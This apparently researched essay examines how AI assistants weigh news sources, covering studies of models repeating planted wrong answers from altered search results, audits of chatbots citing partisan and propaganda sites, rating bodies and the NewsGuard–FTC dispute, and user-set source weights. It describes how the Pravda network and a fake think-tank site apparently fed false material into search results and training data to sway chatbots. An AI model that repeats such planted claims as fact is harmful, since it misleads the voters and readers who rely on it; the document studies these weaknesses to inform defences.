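Language models often follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and altered the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. The models repeated the wrong answer in 68% of cases, and in 56% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered results.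 Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up correct answers in 33–40% of cases.

Models kept more of their correct answers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5 kept 92% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. The models in that experiment saw a single sentence attributing a figure to a website, which is easier to dismiss than a page of search results that agree. A user who gives a bad outlet a high weight therefore can't count on the model to correct the mistake from its own knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that labelling search results as low reliability reduced errors somewhat in every model they tried it on, and that instructions to verify results worked best overall.

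How much a model should defer to a source also depends on how much the model knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no rule based on the source alone is best when the model's competence varies enough between questions. An outlet that is right 70% of the time could help a model on Icelandic local politics and mislead it on arithmetic, so one fixed weight can't be right for both.

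Trusted outlets can also pass on claims from distrusted ones. If Vísir repeats a story from Útvarp Saga without naming it, the voter's low weight for the station has no effect on Vísir's page. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves for a simple case that setting the weights more precisely won't solve this. Two outlets that agree can have the same reports and reliability scores whether or not one copied the other, so no formula that uses only the reports and scores can always be right.

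The assistant needs to know where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives models links from each report to the reports it relied on, and calculates the correct probability from the original observations. Web pages rarely come with such links, and a model may not use them properly even when it has them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that models can recognise signs of shared origin or reliability without using them.

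### How to test a control

If the control works, changing a source's weight should move the answer in the right direction, by roughly the right amount, and leave unrelated answers unchanged. In the earlier example, lowering outlet C's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 should raise the probability that the EU has made a written offer from about 0.5 to about 0.86. An assistant that raised it only to 0.55 would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. Its answers to questions that C had not reported on should stay the same.

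The best evidence that models can get the amount right comes from Shao and colleagues, who used artificial cases with a known correct probability. Two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers told the models to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched this rule almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports were independent.

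Obeying the rule made their answers worse because the rule discarded good evidence. If all six independent reports said yes and the starting probability was 0.5, the correct probability would be about 0.98, but the rule gives 0.78. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. An assistant can therefore pass a test of obedience and still mislead its user if the instruction was poor. These prompts also gave the models every number they needed, which a page of news articles does not.

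The third condition may be the hardest to meet. When Pradhan and Goley told models to check the statistics, the models that became less trusting of impossible figures also became less trusting of valid ones. An instruction to distrust one outlet might similarly make an assistant trust every outlet less. An instruction about an outlet may also fail to carry over to its social media posts. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its handle on X.

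Asking the assistant whether it trusts an outlet less cannot replace such tests. Schuster and colleagues compared the sources models said were more credible with the sources they followed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model said one source was more credible but followed the other.

No published study appears to have tested all three conditions for weights that users set themselves. In the experiments described here, researchers chose the labels and often invented the sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users, most of whom agreed that an assistant should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. The survey didn't cover who should decide which sources are reliable.

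## Can one set of weights serve everyone?

If assistants give reliable sources more influence, somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. The developer could decide once for everyone and not let users change the evidential weights. The case for this is strong, but it depends on finding someone who can judge sources well.

### The case for fixed weights

An evidential weight should reflect a source's reliability, which doesn't depend on who is reading it. Two Icelandic voters can prefer different newspapers without either being wrong, but if one sets RÚV's chance of being right at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, at least one of them is mistaken, and the mistake will affect every answer that relies on RÚV. On this view, users should not choose their own evidential weights.

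Most users also lack the time and knowledge to judge sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims to several assistants, wording each six ways. GPT-5 alone cited 2,425 different websites, more than any user will research. A developer or rating body can pay people to research them and spread the cost over millions of users.

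With fixed weights, two voters who ask the same question before a referendum should get much the same account of the facts. Mistakes are also easier to find and correct. A journalist who notices a bad answer knows other people are probably getting it too, and the developer can correct it for all of them at once. If everyone had personal weights, the journalist might never see the answer that misled a neighbour.

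Fixed weights make the company clearly responsible for what its assistant says. If the assistant recommends a quack cure, the company can't reply that the customer chose the settings. Fixed weights also protect users from being talked into bad settings. Someone selling a food supplement could tell followers to trust six websites and distrust every health agency, and a follower who did so would then hear the sales pitch from an assistant that seemed independent.

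A developer that gives every user the same weights can still vary them by subject and revise them over time. The argument for shared weights fails only if the developer's judgment is poor or people have good reason to reject that judgment.

### How well assistants choose sources by default

Vykopal and colleagues tested ChatGPT with two models, Perplexity, and Qwen Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used claims about health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They classified the websites the assistants cited mainly by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

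| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to low-credibility sites | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The citation percentages exclude unrated websites. The remaining citations fell between the two groups, as social media did. ChatGPT gave 14 to 20 sources per answer, so even a 2% share of bad citations put a disinformation site in about one answer in seven. The problem was worst in answers about the war in Ukraine, which cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them with ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

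The researchers posed as a fact-checker in half of the conversations and as someone who believed the claim and wanted confirmation in the other half. The role made little difference to the sources the assistants cited. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility citations was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, while Perplexity's was 0.8% and 0.6%, and the margins of error overlapped for every assistant. This is encouraging for fixed weights, because the default choice of sources mostly stayed the same even when users made clear what they wanted to hear.

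The results are less encouraging about equal treatment, because two people using the same product may get sources of quite different quality without either changing a setting. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 69.8% otherwise. The averages imply that only about one answer in ten used this mode, and it may have been used for different questions.

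These claims were also fairly easy to research, because the team took them all from fact-checkers' articles. Results were much worse for election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit that NewsGuard's analysts published in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan websites made to look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

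ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so the gap between Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) is a single answer. NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites, so the audit doesn't show how often an ordinary election question would turn one up. NewsGuard also sells source ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it stands to gain when the chatbots' own sourcing looks bad.

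NPR, the American public radio network, has no such product and got a similar result for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the chatbot cited a network of imitation local news sites in 19, or about half, of its responses about competitive House races. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a developer's defaults can handle such sites better than ChatGPT's did.

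A partisan site can describe a candidate's policies accurately, so citing one isn't necessarily a mistake. Leaving out who publishes it is harder to defend. A label would fix that without changing the source's weight, if someone had already identified the publisher.

Rating bodies have trouble with this kind of site. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan publications Novaknown discusses, registered its web address on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit came out. A study that leaves unrated sites out of its percentages, as Vykopal and colleagues' does, could have missed it. Fixed weights need a sensible rule for sources nobody has assessed yet, and that rule may matter more in an election than the scores of well-known newspapers.

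Choosing better sources would fix only some of the problems with assistants' answers. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing problems included missing and misleading attributions, which can occur even when the source is excellent. The broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they aren't neutral judges, but they were well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their stories.

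The strictest form of fixed weighting is to let the assistant read only a vetted collection. Einarsson and colleagues compared web search with a curated archive of about 670 editor-approved answers about the EU. Reviewers flagged the archive's articles far less often than web pages, and only for being out of date, since experts had written them between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated them. When the archive didn't cover a question, the model usually said so, which is honest but not much help to someone voting in 2026. Most of the difference in quality between the two methods disappeared when the researchers set aside whether an answer addressed the question.

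### Do the rating bodies agree?

Experts agree fairly well about which outlets are reliable, which gives developers a basis for a common standard. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and combined them into one list of 11,520 websites.

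Agreement between raters, like agreement between news outlets, is weaker evidence when they rely on each other. One of the six sets, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so those two were bound to agree. Raters can also share assumptions about what good journalism looks like. And if a list includes both Reuters and sites that invent stories, raters will show high agreement overall even if they rank two ordinary newspapers differently.

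None of these bodies directly measures how often a source's reports turn out to be true. NewsGuard's score, for instance, also includes points for transparency. An outlet that discloses its owners and labels its advertising will probably be more accurate than one that does neither, but a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of an outlet's stories are true.

Language models could rate many more websites than human experts can. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate 7,523 sites from 0 to 1, then compared the results with Lin and colleagues' combined list of expert ratings. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other but only 0.59 with the experts'. The models therefore seem to share errors, which limits how well one model's ratings can check another's.

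Larger models more often declined to rate a site they didn't know, while smaller ones tended to make up a rating. Five of the eight mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones that can look up a site would probably avoid this kind of mistake.

The political results may be more lasting, since Khan and colleagues found similar preferences in later models. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' ratings from each model's ratings for 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one American party. By default, all eight models rated left-leaning sites higher than the experts did. Telling a model it was a Republican reversed the bias. Telling it it was an Independent removed the significant bias in half of the models and brought the ratings closer to the experts' than they were by default.

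This method treats the experts' ratings as neutral, but the experts rated left-leaning sites higher on average. If that gap reflects a real difference in accuracy, the models exaggerate it. If it partly reflects the experts' politics, the study understates the models' bias. Either way, a developer who leaves source weights to the model hasn't given users a neutral standard.

### Crowds and algorithms

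A politically balanced group of ordinary people can rate news sources much as professional fact-checkers do. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,010 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. The sites included mainstream outlets, highly partisan ones, and ones that published false stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But with the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

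This result supports a common standard more than it supports individual settings. One person's ratings contain a lot of error and partisan feeling, which partly cancel out when a thousand people's ratings are averaged. The result also answers the complaint that a common standard must come from an elite, because a developer could average the ratings of a random, politically balanced sample of users. The sample would have to be random because supporters of an outlet could otherwise organise to raise its score.

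The method has a serious weakness with little-known outlets. The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who hadn't heard of a site. People apparently distrusted sites they didn't recognise, which helps them reject fake news sites but also leads them to underrate new or specialised outlets that do careful work. The 60 sites also came from three quite distinct groups, so a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the public can tell a good newspaper from a slightly better one.

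*Truth-discovery* algorithms need no raters. They start from conflicting reports and estimate which answers are right and which sources are reliable at the same time. A well-known early example is TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Give every source equal weight and take the majority answer to each question.
2. Score each source by how often it matched those answers.
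3. Turn the scores into likelihood ratios, decide each question again, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose five outlets answer six yes-or-no questions. K and L say yes to all six, while M, N and O each say no to three.

| Outlet | Questions it answers "no" | Matches with the majority | Likelihood ratio | Matches after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | None | 5 of 6 | 5 | 6 of 6 |
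| L | None | 5 of 6 | 5 | 6 of 6 |
| M | 1, 2, 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| N | 3, 4, 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| O | 1, 5, 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 3 of 6 |

The first vote gives yes on questions 1 to 5 and no on question 6, by three outlets to two. K and L match the majority five times out of six, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 5 (5/6 divided by 1/6). The other three outlets get 2. On question 6, the two yes votes now count for 5 × 5 = 25 and the three no votes for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The answer changes to yes, with a probability of about 0.76 if yes and no were initially equally likely.

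After this change, K and L have perfect records and the other three score no better than a coin toss, so the next round gives those three no weight. A perfect record would give K and L an infinite likelihood ratio, so a practical version has to cap the scores.

All of this came from the outlets' agreement with each other, without any outside facts. If L had copied K, the algorithm would have rewarded the copying. Counting K and L as one outlet would leave "no" ahead by three to one on question 6, and the reweighting would no longer reverse that result. Truth discovery can also entrench a popular error, because the first majority sets the scores that decide every later round.

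Some versions try to detect copying. The method can also work on a very large scale. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, researchers at Google (Dong and colleagues, 2015) applied a related method to 2.8 billion facts taken from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The method suits facts that fit in a database, such as a person's nationality, but a site could get all such facts right and still be a poor guide to whether EU membership would ruin Iceland's fisheries.

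### One outlet, many subjects

Even an accurate score can mislead if it covers a whole outlet. Suppose fact-checkers test 100 of a newspaper's reports and find that it got 72 of 80 political stories right but only 10 of 20 health stories, for an overall score of 82%. An assistant that used the overall score would multiply the odds of any claim by about 4.6 when the newspaper affirmed it. The correct multiplier is 9 for politics and 1 for health, so the assistant would underrate the newspaper's political reporting and treat its health stories as good evidence when they provide none.

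Separate scores by subject would solve this, but they need far more data. If an outlet gets 10 of 20 stories on a subject right, its true accuracy on that subject could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Scoring the roughly 12,000 sites in NewsGuard's inventory on ten subjects would also mean maintaining about 120,000 scores. A sensible compromise is to start with an outlet's overall score and adjust it for each subject only as evidence builds up.

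The case for common weights is therefore strongest for the least credible sources. Fact-checkers, rating bodies and balanced crowds all rate established newspapers above sites that invent stories, and a user who disagrees with all of them is probably wrong. There is much less evidence for ranking one established newspaper above another, especially on a subject that few people have checked, so a developer who fixes precise weights for those newspapers is imposing a guess on everyone.

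### Who may rate?

Wikipedia's editors have judged sources in public for years. Their list of "perennial sources" summarises past discussions about outlets that keep coming up. It sorts them into groups such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source. In 2017 the editors decided against using the *Daily Mail* in most cases. The list can also rate an outlet differently by subject, which a single score can't do. For example, it has rated Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other reporting.

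Critics of the list object to both its results and who takes part. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became one of its best-known critics, called in 2025 for an end to what he describes as source blacklists, arguing that they exclude conservative outlets. Jewish organisations criticised the editors in 2024 for declaring the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The process is unusually transparent, since anyone can read the discussions and reopen a decision. But the participants are self-selected volunteers, and nobody balances them politically as Pennycook and Rand balanced their crowd.

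A private rating body raises different objections. NewsGuard announced in February 2023 that it would license its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) objected that the company rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. A score that adds up separate criteria can produce such a ranking, because an outlet that loses points on truthfulness can make them up on disclosure. NewsGuard's own chatbot has a separate rule excluding sites run by hostile foreign powers, which suggests the company doesn't rely on the score alone to catch them.

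The US government has also taken a side. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, calling the demand unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism.

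In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quoted a Supreme Court ruling that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The FTC described its inquiry as an antitrust investigation into collusion in digital advertising. The agency argued that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation and had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

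The FTC has also restricted how NewsGuard's potential customers can use its ratings. The FTC (2025) let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not deny advertising to publishers over their political viewpoints, unless an individual advertiser expressly asks it to. In April 2026 it reached similar settlements with three more advertising groups. It then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its situation worse by keeping more agencies from using its services.

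One settlement is closely relevant to the choice between fixed and user-set weights. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) covers the media-buying business of the advertising group WPP for ten years. WPP may not decide where to place clients' advertisements using lists or ratings based on political viewpoint, on views about the truth of news reporting, or on another organisation's journalistic standards. It may use the same lists if a client expressly tells it to, but it may not pass one client's list on to another.

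The order applies only to advertising, and WPP admitted no wrongdoing. But if a government applied the same rule to AI assistants, developers couldn't build a rating body's scores into their default weights, though each user could switch them on. The ban on sharing lists would be a particular problem for users, because most would rather adopt somebody else's list than research thousands of sites. American developers would have a strong reply, because they can argue that their choice of sources is part of their own speech, whereas an agency spends its clients' money.

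A federal judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction in April 2026 because, according to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, it hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that its lawyer argued the appeal on 6 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked him what harm the FTC's investigation and merger settlement had caused.

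Whatever the court decides, the dispute weakens the argument that fixed weights give users a single accountable party to complain to. If a developer relied on one rating body for everyone's answers, a government could change those answers by putting pressure on that body or going after its contracts. Combining several independent ratings, and publishing tests of outlets on claims already known to be true or false, would make that harder.

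## What would users gain by setting the weights themselves?

Setting their own weights gives users some protection if a government or an owner can skew an assistant's defaults. Supporters of user control can also argue that people have a right to decide whom to trust, that users know things the developer doesn't, and that people who use different weights are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

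### Deciding whom to trust

Adults choose their own newspapers, doctors and priests, sometimes badly, and few people think a company should choose for them. An assistant that discounts a source without telling users makes part of that choice for them. Venkit and colleagues saw that users already skew which sources they get, unintentionally, by how they word their questions. A settings page would let them do this deliberately.

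But an assistant can respect a user's judgment without agreeing with it, just as a librarian can fetch a book without vouching for its contents. It could tell the Icelandic voter what Útvarp Saga reports, or answer from that station alone and say so, without itself concluding that foreign trawlers will arrive on the first day. Autonomy is therefore a good reason to let users pick the sources an assistant reads, but a weaker reason to let them decide what it asserts as fact.

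Some distrust is well grounded in experience. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama and misled them about their treatment. The men's descendants have reason to discount the agency's assurances about risks to patients like them, but much less reason to doubt its count of measles cases. Users can express that difference in a written instruction, but not with a single slider for the agency.

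### Knowledge the developer lacks

Suppose an Icelandic harbour master reads a local news site that no rating body has assessed. She has checked 20 of its stories about landings and quotas, and 18 were right. If the assistant assumes that unknown sites are right 60% of the time, a report from this one multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no claim by 1.5. Her checks suggest the site is right 90% of the time, which would multiply the odds by 9. With only 20 stories checked, the site's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, but even 70% would multiply the odds by 2.3.

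Specialists also know the sources in their own fields. A pharmacologist may know that a respectable-looking journal prints almost anything for a fee. Developers can't know this much about thousands of small sources, and the ordinary readers in Pennycook and Rand's study were worst at judging outlets that few people knew.

The harbour master's weight is useful because she learned which stories were right, which few newspaper readers do. But a settings page can't distinguish her rating from one based on habit or loyalty. Her knowledge would also do more good if she could submit the 20 checked stories to a rating body, because that might improve the default for everyone.

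A source's closeness to a place or culture can't replace a record of checked reports as evidence of its reliability. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four language models that share a base but had further training for different linguistic communities. It tests them on ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models can't establish a general rule, but users who choose an assistant trained for a particular community may not get the local judgment they expect.

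### Protection from whoever controls the defaults

Owners and governments try to influence what chatbots say. The clearest case inside a company is the xAI employee's instruction to Grok about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of "ideological neutrality".

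European governments have intervened too, mainly against Russian propaganda. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned outlets. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute, which ranks dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics Russia uses in its strategic narratives. Many people would welcome Estonia's standard and reject China's, but a developer who builds one government's standard into the defaults may find it harder to refuse another's.

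Advertisers also have a motive to influence the default weights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. A supplement maker that buys ads beside health answers would care which studies those answers cite. This is a reason to monitor the defaults, although it doesn't show that anyone has skewed them.

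User-set weights only partly protect against an owner who is willing to skew the defaults. The weights run on the developer's software, so the same owner could also weaken the setting. They also help only people who suspect that something is wrong. They may be most useful for detecting interference, because anyone could ask the same question under different weights and publish the answers. Someone who distrusts the owner altogether would do better to switch assistants.

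### The Pravda network

Outsiders can also skew an assistant's defaults by changing what it finds. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites do no original reporting and repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that it was targeting chatbots rather than human readers. In their audit for NewsGuard, which used 15 false stories according to The Decoder, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

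*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the size of the problem. In April 2025 its researchers, working from Britain and Switzerland, put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and failing to separate claims chatbots endorsed from claims they flagged as disinformation.

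Much of the disagreement is about which questions to ask. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites in the 416 answers were in response to very specific prompts about matters that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Researchers call this lack of coverage a *data void*. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked broader questions about the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 responses, but only two links to Pravda sites.

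The figures are much higher when researchers ask only about data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. For example, Mistral falsely stated that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Most people will therefore rarely encounter such claims, but someone who asks about an obscure village in a war zone may well.

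### Would a block list have stopped it?

GDI tested Claude with and without a block list of 191 sites that GDI attributed to hostile states. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the disputed claim in one condition and 13 in the other, so there is no sign that blocking the sites made the answers more accurate. With 34 answers, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

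Claims from a blocked source can still reach an assistant through other sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documented Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources, and few users would block Wikipedia. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes research by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims of one sanctioned Russian organisation. The researchers warned that propagandists were placing false material on credible-looking sites.

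*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a block list misses. Trained coders read 2,183 search results from January 2024, in nine languages, and marked those that supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. A block list that merged four public collections of propaganda sites caught only 35% of the marked results. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international-organisation or fact-checking sites. More than half of the pages the list flagged did not support the narrative in question.

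The coders marked whether a page supported a narrative, not whether it was false, so not every miss is a failure. One missed page, a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, argued that sanctions on Russia were backfiring on Europe, and a reader might reasonably want to see it. But the study shows the advantage of judging each page separately. GPT-5.4, which read the text and not just the address, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of its flags were correct.

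New sites are a further problem for block lists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that an advertising firm built with Israeli government money. The site posed as an American think tank and published a hundred "reports" in nine days to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. No user could have put it on a block list in advance, although an allow list would have kept it out.

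No source setting helps once propaganda is in the training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That doesn't prove that any model learned from them, since developers filter the archive first. *Pravda in the pipeline* also describes another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, but the researchers couldn't get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned domains before training, which a user can't do.

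### When an outlet asks to be trusted

User control would also give propagandists a new target, the users' settings. Ordinary publishers already ask readers to select them on Google, which offers site owners a link and a button that readers can use to add a site to their preferred sources. The technology site Tom's Hardware, for example, has ended articles with this request. A propaganda outlet could do the same wherever it can legally operate, since Google doesn't require sites to have a good record to use the feature.

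The Pravda network would gain little from user-set weights because it has few readers it could ask to raise its weight. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. RT, or a partisan broadcaster with a loyal audience, could gain much more.

If the setting is a display preference, the outlet's followers will see more links to a site they already read. A setting that changes how much the assistant trusts the outlet as evidence is more dangerous, because the assistant would start to present the outlet's claims as its own conclusions.

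But such a campaign affects only the people it persuades. If 2% of a country's users marked the outlet as trusted, the other 98% would get the same answers as before, whereas a poisoned default can mislead anyone who asks. This limit would disappear if the developer used users' choices to adjust the default ranking.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Shared defaults matter more as people rely on assistants to settle facts. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, cites a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already used chatbots that way.

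If one default is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, everyone who relies on it will be wrong on the same 10%. Suppose instead that eleven people use their own settings, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, because six or more of them will rarely be wrong on the same question. The Marquis de Condorcet published this principle in 1785.

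The table compares this case with the default and with two less favourable ones.

| How the eleven people get their answers | One person's errors per 100 questions | The majority's errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One default, right 90% of the time | 10 | 10 |
| Own settings, each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 30 | 8 |
| The same, but on one question in five they all rely on a single story, itself right 70% of the time | 30 | 12 |
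| Own settings, each right 60% of the time, independent errors | 40 | 25 |

Each person in the second row makes three times as many mistakes as they would under the default, so they gain only if they pool their views. Eleven neighbours who each ask about a medicine's dose don't pool their answers, so the default would serve them better. A referendum does pool people's views, but they vote on their values as well as on the facts.

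Independence is also hard to achieve. Whatever source weights they choose, users of one assistant share a model, its training data and often the same few news stories. In this example, the majority does worse than the default once all eleven people rely on the same story for more than about one question in ten. If many of them copied one influencer's settings, their errors would overlap even more.

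Variety also helps without a vote. If their errors were independent, all eleven people would be wrong about the same question only about twice in a million questions, so somebody could nearly always object. But this helps only if they talk to each other and the one who is right persuades the rest.

AI assistants already differ in the sources they use. EU DisinfoLab summarises a study of 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany. For news, ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries drew more on government and civil society sources. A voter who asks two assistants gets some of the benefit of diverse sources without setting any weights.

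### Pluralistic alignment and middleware

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways one model can serve people who disagree. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" one adopts a particular perspective on request, and a "distributional" one gives each answer in proportion to how many people in a population hold it.

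User-set weights are a kind of steering. For the trawler question, the Overton approach may suit the voter better, because the assistant would set out each outlet's claims and evidence without making the voter choose a favourite first. This approach still relies on the developer's judgment, because somebody must decide which answers are reasonable. Pluralism is also better suited to disagreements about what Iceland should want than to disagreements about what a treaty says.

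Most people who wanted their own weights would have to use ones that someone else had set. In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a way to do this for social media, called "middleware". Independent companies would filter or rank a platform's content, and each user would choose a company. The social network Bluesky has partly implemented this idea by letting users subscribe to feeds and labelling services that outsiders run.

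An assistant could let the voter load source weights from a university, a consumer group or a newspaper. This would combine expert knowledge with personal choice, and a government that wanted to change everyone's answers would have to pressure several providers. The legal scholar Daphne Keller warned in 2021 that middleware for social media raised difficult questions about privacy and how providers would earn money. Privacy should be easier to protect here, because a developer can apply a downloaded list without showing the provider any conversations. The funding problem is harder to solve, because a provider with few paying users may be tempted to take payments from the outlets it rates.

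### What EU law grants

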